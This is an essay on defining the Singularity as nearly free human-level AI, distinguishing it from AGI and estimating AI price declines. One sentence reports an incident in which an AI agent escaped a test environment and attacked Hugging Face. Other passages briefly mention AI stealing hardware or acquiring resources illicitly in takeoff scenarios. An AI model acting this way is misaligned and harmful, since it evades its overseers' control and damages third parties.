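# The Singularity as nearly free human-level intelligence, and how it differs from AGI

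## What do "AGI" and "the Singularity" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that can do the thinking a person can do. "The Singularity" is an older and looser term for a time when technology changes so fast that ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. People often treat the two as one event, a habit Miessler complains about in *What the Singularity Actually Means*. Transpolitica's book chapter *What is the Singularity?* opens by equating the Singularity with the creation of AGI, then goes through four other uses of the word.

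The Singularity can also be defined by price, as the point at which human-level intelligence becomes nearly free. The reasoning is that new technology comes from thinking, which has so far been done by a limited number of human minds that are slow to train and expensive to hire. If thinking cost next to nothing, that limit would disappear. "Nearly free" is vague, but a workable threshold is 1% of the human wage for the same work, so a job for which a person would charge $50 would have to cost 50 cents or less. The exact percentage is arbitrary, but choosing one makes the claim checkable.

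### Definitions of AGI, and whether they mention cost

The economics paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) defines AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human levels. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a weaker definition as the usual one, an AI that matches or surpasses people across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks. A system could meet the weaker definition for years without meeting the stronger one. Neither definition limits what the AI can cost to run, so a machine that could do any office job at a million dollars an hour would qualify under both.

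The definition of a related term, transformative AI, comes closer to including cost. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes the term from the writer Holden Karnofsky and uses it to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper sets a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI than for AGI, because the technology must also have wide economic applicability. A machine too expensive to use would presumably fail that condition, though the paper's definition leaves this implicit.

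One reported definition of AGI is based on money. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaked documents indicated that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. That measures what customers pay in total, so a system could reach it by selling a little thinking at a high price or a lot at a low price. The same page describes a more basic problem with the phrase "human level", since people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work. This also complicates price comparisons, because the wage to compare against depends on whose work the machine is doing.

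In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, the research group AI Impacts distinguishes between a machine that can replicate human thinking at any cost and one that can do so for the same cost as a human. It says people tend to imagine the two arriving at the same time.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and engineers usually measure it in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. *Inference* means running a trained model to get answers from it. A *token* is a unit of text, roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and AI companies measure and bill most use by the token. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a given date. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time someone asks a question, so the price of using a model mainly covers inference, though the developer also has to recover the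 cost of training.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The term "singularity" entered this subject through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague, Ulam wrote that they had discussed how technology was accelerating and changing human life. In his paraphrase, these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam did not mention thinking machines, a date or a price in this passage.

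In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000. No one did, but later writers kept his argument. It starts from a machine well above human level, so AGI in the sense of matching people would not by itself satisfy Good's premise.

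Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "Singularity" the standard name. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a single powerful computer, a large network that "wakes up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Whichever came first, the Singularity would be "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because Vinge thought people cannot forecast what minds greater than their own will do. He had noticed this problem as a novelist, when writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept reaching a future they could not describe.

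Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good. Von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Under the price definition, the Singularity could well be such a glut, because human-level thinking at a cent an hour would be a vast supply of minds no better than those that already exist.

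Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, if greatly speeded up, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years' worth of experience. The example separates "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running much faster, from the "strong" kind, which differs in quality. It is less damaging to the case for cheap human-level intelligence than it looks, because people have produced science, which no number of dogs has done, and have produced more of it with more researchers and more time. There is a real disagreement between the older definitions and the price definition over whether a large quantity of ordinary human thinking is enough to transform technology or something smarter is needed.

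### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, did the most to popularize the idea and to tie it to cost. Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his version people eventually merge with their machines, while in Good's and (mostly) Vinge's they are left behind.

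Kurzweil distinguishes human-level AI from the Singularity. In the question-and-answer text that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that machines will match the range and subtlety of human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Asked whether that is the Singularity, he answers that it is "just the precursor". He expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, which means conversing by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects machines to redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people cannot follow. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps both dates.

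Kurzweil's case for 2045 rests on how much computing a fixed sum of money will buy. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation from his book, with page numbers. Kurzweil takes 10^16 calculations per second as enough to do the work of one human brain, and 10^26 as the total for all living people, counted as ten billion brains. He assumes that by 2030 the world will spend $10^12, a trillion dollars, on computing each year, which is a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, he projects, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second, so one year's spending will buy 10^26, equal to the human total. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26, and one year's spending will buy 10^35, a billion times the human total. Kurzweil places the Singularity at that point.

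Dividing the $1,000 by the number of brains gives a price, which he does not himself calculate for these dates:

| Date in Kurzweil's forecast | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Equivalent in human brains | Hardware price of one brain's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | 10^16 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Early 2030s | 10^17 | 10 | $100 |
| Mid-2040s | 10^26 | 10 billion | $0.0000001 |

On these figures, the price definition is met long before 2045. Hardware that costs $100, lasts for years and does one person's thinking costs far less than 1% of an ordinary salary in a rich country, before counting electricity and software. Kurzweil expects such hardware in the early 2030s, soon after his date for the Turing test, but he expressly declines to call it the Singularity because, he says, it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of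 the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough, or why the threshold should be a factor of a billion. The figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic ought to have happened. The price definition can therefore use Kurzweil's measure, but it describes a different event from the one he dates to 2045.

His figures are also only roughly consistent. In the question-and-answer text, $1,000 buys a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, a hundred times the 10^17 calculations per second in the table. In the book, he allows for this by giving a thousandfold range for the early 2030s, from 10^26 to 10^29 calculations per second for a year's spending.

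The pace is a bigger problem. To go from one brain per $1,000 in 2020 to ten billion brains per $1,000 in 2045, computing per dollar has to double about every nine months for twenty-five years. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time of information technologies at about a year, and he expected the rate of growth itself to rise. His 2024 book puts it at about sixteen months. It also reports that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That matches sixteen-month doublings over eighteen years, whereas yearly doublings would have given a factor of about 260,000. If the doubling time stayed at sixteen months, the ten-billion-fold gain would take about 44 years instead of 25. Kurzweil writes that the world has kept on schedule for the Singularity, but his own numbers seem to show slower progress than that schedule requires.

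Kurzweil agreed in 2005 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected the missing software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. In 2024 he points to GPT-4 and Gemini as encouraging steps, but these are large language models, which learn from text. Transpolitica objects to dating the Singularity by what $1,000 of hardware buys, partly because software breakthroughs follow no simple exponential curve and partly because the shrinking of transistors has slowed. The 2029 date depends less on the arithmetic above, since a machine can pass a Turing test whatever it costs.

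We can't conclude much from Kurzweil's general record of predictions. He put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

The name "Singularity" suggests something infinite, because in mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as in division by zero. Kurzweil uses the term as a metaphor and expects growth rates to stay finite. On physical grounds, *The Economics of p(doom)* also rules out output that reaches infinity in finite time.

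### Where the price definition comes from

The price definition has several antecedents but no agreed source. The closest early one is the economist Robin Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from prior trends, followed by very rapid change, and counts the farming and industrial revolutions as earlier cases. He proposes that a computer copy of a human brain could cause the next one. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, but its first copy might cost only millions, and the millionth "perhaps thousands or less". Mass production would then supply intelligent, highly trained labour, the one input that has stayed scarce throughout history.

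Unlike Vinge, Hanson does not require machines to be smarter than people. He thinks machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people, and are cheap to copy, would be enough to cause very rapid growth. He defines the singularity by that growth and treats cheapness as the cause. Other economic uses of the term are similar. For example, Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* proposes measuring the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy.

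Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly linked the Singularity to price more closely than anyone else. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he forecast that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and argued that with those two and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He also expected the cost of intelligence to fall close to that of electricity (Trabucchi, *What is the 'gentle singularity' of Sam Altman the CEO of OpenAi?*). The next month he said that the industry looked about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2025). By then the idea had also reached investment marketing, where Real Vision, a financial media company, advertised an "Economic Singularity" in which AGI models gain power while their costs collapse.

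A year later, Altman used the word without referring to price. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026, and Elon Musk posted a similar claim. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discussed the remarks alongside an incident that month, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that a singularity would also require an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, which had not happened. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) also rejected the claim. Altman was talking about how capable the systems had become, and Jackson about whether they were independent of people. Neither compared the cost of a machine's work with a person's wage for the same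 job, as the price definition requires.

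## How does building human-level AI differ from making it nearly free?

A machine that can do any mental work a person can do would be AGI even if it were very expensive to run. The price of its work could then fall to *wage parity*, where the machine does a piece of work for what a person would charge. If the price fell another hundredfold, to 1% of the wage, the work would be nearly free. AGI, wage parity and nearly free work could arrive years apart or at about the same time.

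In a 2015 AI Impacts article, Katja Grace distinguished human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. She thought the first could plausibly come years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically. An employer who can hire a person for $50 an hour has little reason to spend $1,000 an hour on AI that does the same work, unless the work is urgent or nobody suitable is available.

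Human-level AI that costs as much per hour as a human worker would still be expensive. A company that spends $1 million a year on engineers at $50 an hour gets 20,000 hours of work, and the same money would buy 20,000 hours of machine work at that wage. At 1% of the wage, it would buy 2 million hours. Even at equal cost, the company could add machines without waiting for people to grow up and train, but it would pay a full wage for each extra hour. The argument that cheap intelligence would free technology from its limits therefore depends on the hundredfold fall in cost as well as on human-level ability.

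Which threshold matters depends on the question. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) considers whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level, and concludes that the term is useful both with and without a limit on cost. The questions of how people will react to such a machine and whether it will acquire resources illicitly arise whatever it costs. But it must cost about as much as a human to replace people at work, produce very fast economic growth, or speed up legitimate AI development into an intelligence explosion.

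Some existing AI systems can do a task, but only at a price few buyers would pay for routine work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of o3-high, an OpenAI reasoning model run at an expensive setting, at about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The model showed that a machine could do the puzzles, but at that price there was no reason to stop paying people to do them.

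Human-level AI might also never become as cheap as a person. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers can build a machine as clever as John von Neumann but people remain cheaper to produce. Extra thinking brings so little that millions of machine von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and nobody finds them worth the cost. Yudkowsky presents this as one of several positions in a debate and does not predict it, but it shows that AGI could exist without intelligence ever becoming nearly free.

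### A survey milestone that includes the price

Some well-known forecasts of human-level AI predict when it will cost less than human labor. For the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the researchers contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They chose this milestone because they expected profound social consequences if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people.

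*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, gives the fuller wording. Respondents were to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The milestone is therefore reached when someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply, even if no employer has bought one.

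A year taken from these surveys is therefore the year when machines would cost less than human workers on every task. The last task to reach that point sets the date, so by then machines would probably be doing many other tasks for far less than the human wage. But the definition doesn't require any task to be nearly free, since a machine that does $50 of human work for $49.99 meets it.

An earlier questionnaire by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defines high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a lower bar than in the other surveys because it puts no limit on cost, uses "most" where they use "every", and requires the machine only to match human performance. A researcher could consistently give quite different years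 for the two definitions, so anyone comparing the forecasts has to allow for the difference.

### How long the gap might last

If the price of a fixed kind of work falls by the same factor *f* every year, then a starting price P₀ becomes P₀ / *f*ᵗ after *t* years. Setting that equal to a target price P₁ and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

*t* = ln(P₀ / P₁) / ln(*f*)

Prices here are for the amount of work a human does in an hour, however long the machine takes to do it. Two estimates of *f* give a range. *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a calculation by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues find that it falls 5- to 10-fold, and the table uses the 5-fold figure. The table also includes a much slower case, the traditional pace of Moore's law,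 in which the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months.

| Fall in price per hour of work | Ratio | Years at 13x a year | Years at 5x a year | Years at 2x per 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $50 (wage parity) | 20 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| $50 to $0.50 (nearly free) | 100 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 10 |

The $1,000 is an illustration, because nobody knows what the first human-level system will cost to run. A much higher starting price would add less time than one might expect. AI Impacts' figure of $10 billion a year is $5 million an hour over 2,000 working hours, or 100,000 times the $50 wage. The price would fall to that wage in 4.5 years if it dropped by a factor of 13 each year, or in 7.2 years if it dropped by a factor of 5.

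The time from parity to nearly free depends on how fast the price falls and on the choice of 1% as the threshold, not on the starting price or the wage. A 10% threshold would halve the time, and a 0.1% threshold would lengthen it by half. At the measured rates of decline, neither change would turn a few years into a few decades. If the decline slowed to the pace of Moore's law, the hundredfold fall would take about ten years.

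A constant rate of decline is doubtful. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the price of a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter when it first appears, but by only 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates equal yearly falls of about 75-fold and a little under 5-fold. If the quarterly rate slid evenly from 66% to 32% over two years and then stayed there, the price would take about ten months to fall from $1,000 to $50, and a further two and a half years to reach 50 cents. Compared with a constant 13-fold yearly fall, the price would reach parity sooner but become nearly free slightly later.

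One possible reason for the fast early fall in prices, reported in the article, is that sellers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of that fall would then be a one-time drop in profit margins. Also, the measured rates are for the cheapest model that reaches a set score on a benchmark, and the price of a machine that could do a whole profession might fall at a different rate.

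AI Impacts had other reasons to be wary of estimating the gap. It observed that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which would suggest a short wait for parity (about 11 months if costs fall 13-fold a year, or 17 months if they fall fivefold). But some applications cost much more, and an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person. A slow machine could do an hour's worth of human work cheaply but take too long to meet a deadline, so an estimate based on price alone could put parity too early.

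Competition from machines might also lower the human wage, and a threshold set at 1% of that wage would fall with it. Using the wage from before the competition began keeps the threshold fixed, although an employer deciding whom to hire will look at the current wage.

### Why the thresholds might coincide

There is a good argument against the assumption so far that human-level AI will start out expensive. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, and the developer can then use them to run copies of the finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the number of copies would be in the "millions". Ord writes that, on past trends, one might expect the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour. Their developer could immediately put them to work at a large profit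 and spend it on renting chips for more copies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* makes a rough count for a real model, GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for running models, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converts tokens into workdays in two ways:

- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At one machine token per human token, GPT-5's output equals the work of about 80 million people.
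- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. On that basis its output equals 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combines the two to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The count covers only tasks GPT-5 can do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. A count based on the brain's computing power is much lower. Epoch AI gets about 100,000 workers by assuming a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 would give only about 12,000.

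Dividing the cost of the chips by the number of workers turns the count into a price. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour. The chips then cost about $23 million a day, and spreading that over 7 million eight-hour workdays gives about 41 cents an hour. This is just under 1% of a $50 wage. With only 400,000 workers, the price would be about $7 an hour. A human-level system that needed no more computing than GPT-5 could therefore be below wage parity on its first day, and might already be nearly free. (At OpenAI's prices the margin is smaller. Epoch AI reckons that an hour's debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for an engineer.)

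But the first human-level system may well need far more computing than that for each piece of work. Ord mainly discusses *inference scaling*, which means getting better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. If developers reach human level by scaling inference a hundredfold, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number a hundred times slower. Each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of use by up to ten times. At the maximum rate, a hundredfold increase would raise the price in the illustration above from 41 cents to $41 an hour, nearly the human wage, and a thousandfold increase would put it well above that wage. Ord thinks there could be an initial period when human-level systems exist but cost more than the equivalent human labour.

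Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies to Ord on how long such a period would last. It accepts that harder tasks often require more steps, so each one has a large inference cost, and that serving more customers doesn't spread this cost as it does the cost of training. But it argues that the price of any fixed capability then falls quickly. A hundredfold increase in inference is a heavy burden, but price declines of 13x or 5x a year would offset it in 1.8 or 2.9 years.

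For many kinds of work, human-level AI could easily cost no more than human labor as soon as it exists, since a developer has millions of chip-hours to sell and an obvious reason to undercut people. It seems less likely to be nearly free that soon. Developers can increase inference compute at will, so the first system to do something very hard will probably be running at a setting few people would pay for, as with o3-high. There would then be a short gap between building human-level AI and making it nearly free. A long gap would require the price decline to slow sharply, or the first systems to be extraordinarily expensive.

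### Objections to defining the Singularity by price

An obvious objection to defining the Singularity as nearly free human-level intelligence is that most people didn't use the word that way. Yudkowsky (2007) sorts its uses into three schools: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's unpredictable future, and the intelligence explosion, which is Good's idea and his own. Cheap human-level thinking involves neither superhuman minds nor an unforeseeable future. Miessler says AGI would add a billion professionals to the world, which would be an enormous change but a forecastable one, because we already know what doctors and engineers do.

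Miessler's reply works better for some professions than for others. We know roughly what a hundred times as many accountants would do. We also know how researchers spend their days, but not what a hundred times as many of them would discover, and new technology comes from those discoveries. A world with nearly free research could therefore be hard to predict even if no machine were cleverer than a good scientist. Vinge had a stronger kind of unpredictability in mind when he wrote that our old models would have to be discarded, so the price definition doesn't suit anyone who wants "Singularity" to keep his meaning.

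Yudkowsky warns that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up, which he notes people now often call a "Singularity". This is a reason to give the two ideas separate names. His example of a speed-up is Robin Hanson's 1998 model, in which an economy with computer copies of human brains ends up doubling in a matter of months, though no mind in it is smarter than an existing person. Defining the Singularity as nearly free human-level intelligence identifies the cause of such a speed-up.

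An intelligence explosion and nearly free human-level labour could each happen without the other. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, one machine improves itself by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing more hardware, and it might do so while human-level work everywhere else still cost a salary. Human-level labour could also become nearly free while attempts to build anything smarter kept failing. In a middle case, which Yudkowsky calls "intelligence combustion", the first and most expensive AIs do a small part of the world's thinking, and their share grows as they get cheaper. Growth then speeds up gradually, and the price of machine thinking is the key indicator.

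In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky criticizes many definitions of the Singularity for not separating premises from conclusions. For example, one old definition made it the time when technology develops fastest, and he asks what makes that time interesting apart from the definition. Defining the Singularity as nearly free human-level intelligence meets his standard only with an argument attached. The premise is that a shortage of thinking holds technology back, and the conclusion is that technology will expand without that limit once the shortage ends. Calling the event "the Singularity" doesn't make the conclusion true, and someone can accept that human-level intelligence will become nearly free but deny that much will follow.

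#### Does intelligence have one price?

A single "price of intelligence" averages over many different abilities and tasks. Keep the Future Human stresses that intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI can be far beyond people in some and well below them in others. Ord adds that extra inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A user might reasonably use 1,000 times the normal amount of computing on a deep mathematical problem and no extra on an easy question.

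It makes sense to compare costs one job at a time. Ord suggests asking whether the first systems that do a given job better than people cost more or less than the wage for that job, and the 1% threshold can be applied in the same way. Programming might then be nearly free years before management or laboratory work. In *What if AGI is Free?*, Breunig similarly asks what would follow if programmers lost their jobs to AI while anyone who owned a laptop could get programming done for free. He expects models to keep improving at tasks with measurable results and to lag in qualitative ones.

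Pricing by job makes the definition less neat, because someone has to choose which jobs count. The survey definition requires every task, which seems too strict here, since a world with expensive poetry and free engineering could still have runaway technology. The relevant tasks are probably the kinds of thinking needed to develop new technology, and one expensive task among them could matter more than many cheap ones.

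The distinction is harder to apply when a machine's work is cheaper but worse. AI Impacts asks whether a machine would count as human-level if it replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. Under the definition used here, a machine has to do the same work as a person before its price is relevant. But buyers will often accept something worse at 1% of the price, so cheap machines could transform a trade before they match the people in it.

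#### Where is the point?

If the price of human-level AI falls smoothly, nothing special happens as it passes 2%, 1% or 0.5% of the human wage. The 1% threshold is therefore just a marker, not the distinct moment that the word "Singularity" suggests. Wage parity has a slightly better claim to be a turning point, because a buyer who cares only about cost would switch from people to machines then.

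Gradual versions of the Singularity are common. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity…*, notes that Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect very fast change eventually, but Hanson expects it to be gradual and spread out, while Yudkowsky expects it to be sudden and local. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. If an explosion can be gradual, so can a fall in price. It is probably best to treat the price Singularity as a period, as historians treat the industrial revolution, and to use the 1% date only to check whether a forecast was right.

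People's behaviour might mark the period better than a percentage does. Breunig describes meeting a company founder who had told his team never to worry about the cost of language models, a bet that had proved right over the previous year. A resource is close to free in the ordinary sense when people stop counting how much of it they use. However, a start-up can stop counting because tokens are cheap, long before a machine can do everything an employee does, so the founder's attitude is evidence about price and not about human-level ability.

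#### Would enough cheap minds be a superintelligence?

Enough cheap human-level AI could also amount to superintelligence. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario written in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That would equal the amount of thinking done by 50 million people who never sleep. The forecast already calls these AIs superintelligent, so it assumes better thinking as well as more of it. But *Keep the Future Human* also describes superintelligence, at minimum, as many AGIs that each surpass the best human experts and run at 100 times human speed with excellent coordination.

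A large enough organisation of ordinary minds can do things no member could do alone, and a fast one could do them before its rivals noticed. If that is what superintelligence means, nearly free human-level AI probably leads to it quite soon. Defining the Singularity by price would still be useful, because it would identify the cause of superintelligence.

How much additional minds would improve results is an open question. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, results grow only with the logarithm of the amount of thinking, so going from ten minds to ten million would multiply the results by seven. If results instead grew in proportion to the number of minds, the same increase would multiply them by a million. The price of running a mind determines how many someone can afford, but it provides almost no evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

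#### Is the price too late a warning?

Someone worried about safety might object that a definition based on price emphasizes the wrong date, because even one very expensive AGI could be dangerous. A government could pay $1,000 an hour, or $5 million, for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the market price of chips wouldn't limit a machine that stole its computing power.

The objection is correct about danger, and it is a good reason not to use the price definition as a safety threshold. A regulator would want to know both when human-level AI is first built and when it becomes nearly free. The time between the two could be useful. Ord points out that if the first human-level systems cost more than people, researchers could study them for safety, and developers could show them to world leaders, before they had transformative effects on society. At the rates of price decline in the table,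 a system that started at $1,000 an hour would take between one and two years to become as cheap to hire as a person.

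## How fast is the price of a given level of AI performance falling?

The time human-level AI work would take to go from matching human wages to being nearly free depends mostly on the factor by which its price falls each year. Published estimates of that factor for AI performance range from under 2 to 900. Much of the spread comes from what researchers chose to measure, and the more careful recent averages fall between about 5 and 13.

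### Building the price

No company sells "GPT-4-level intelligence" as a product. Companies sell tokens from particular models and replace the models every few months, so anyone who wants the price of fixed performance has to construct it. The method is to choose a test and a score, find the models on sale at a given date that reach the score, and record what the cheapest of them costs. Repeating this at later dates gives a series of prices that mostly steps downwards. In symbols, the price of score *s* at time *t* is

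*P*ₛ(*t*) = the lowest *c*ᵢ(*t*) among all models *i* that score at least *s*

where *c*ᵢ(*t*) is the cost of using model *i*. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price. If the line falls by *g* a year, the price falls by a factor of *e*ᵍ a year. A fall of a share *q* every quarter compounds to a yearly factor of 1/(1 − *q*)⁴.

The data behind an early study of this kind, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) by Epoch AI, make a convenient example. They include a series for a score of 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge:

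| Release date | Cheapest model scoring at least 87% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | $3.50 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

A line fitted to the logarithms of all five prices implies that the price falls about 35-fold a year. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash, the estimate is about sixfold. One unusually cheap model can change the estimate this much because only a handful of models ever become the cheapest at a given level, so the line is fitted to very few points.

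Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, fell 40-fold a year. The data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of the year. A 900-fold annual fall can't last, since two years of it would cut a $10 price to about a thousandth of a cent.

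PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports figures from Stanford's AI Index 2025 on the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of more than 280, or about 19-fold a year. This rate is based on prices at only two dates.

All these figures are prices per token, which can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, while a newer one charges 50 cents per million and uses 20,000. The price per token has halved, but the price of an answer has risen from a tenth of a cent to one cent. This became a serious problem with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, and later studies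 measure the price of running the whole test instead.

### Epoch AI's "price of thought"

The 13-fold figure comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Epoch AI published in September 2026. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the study, they count the tokens each model uses as well as the price of those tokens, and take the cheapest model that reaches each score at each date. Their five tests all have data from 2023 onwards:

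- OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition mathematics
- the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of harder mathematical problems
- GPQA Diamond
- Chess Puzzles
- Mystery Game Puzzles

On average, the price of a fixed score fell by 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. It fell by 50% to 52% a quarter for mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and by 39% to 43% a quarter for the two sets of game puzzles, or about 7- to 9.5-fold a year. The yearly factor therefore varies more than twofold even among tests with known answers, and there is no particular reason to expect the average to apply to work such as running a laboratory.

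The study's most striking case is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, after a correction for guessing. Guessing on a four-choice test gets 25% of answers right on average, so the correction counts 25% as zero, and a corrected 75% means 81.25% of answers right (25% + 0.75 × 75%). OpenAI's o3 reached that level at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, reached it for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop (the rounded prices give 750).

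Over eighteen months, that would be a fall of about 80-fold a year, an extreme case far above the study's own average. The dates also look unreliable. Pplware gives 31 January 2025 as o3's release date, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 itself in April. If the 30-cent figure is for o3, the fall took about fifteen months and the annual rate was even higher.

A bigger reservation is that part of the fall probably happened in one day. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% from 30 July (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The study came out two months later, so its price for Luna probably includes the cut. At the old price, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

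OpenAI said it was passing on savings from more efficient software. A post on its developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, lists 20% lower serving costs from better low-level code for the chips and more than 15% better efficiency in generating tokens. If the two gains multiply, they lower the cost of a token by roughly 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut. OpenAI cut the price of Terra, its mid-range model in the same family, by only 20% that day. Much of Luna's cut was probably a commercial decision, though OpenAI could have had other savings that it didn't list. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them.

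### Electricity, batteries, computing and DNA sequencing

Emberson and Roodman also compare AI with four older technologies. The yearly factors in the table come from Pplware, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time to halve | Time to fall a hundredfold |
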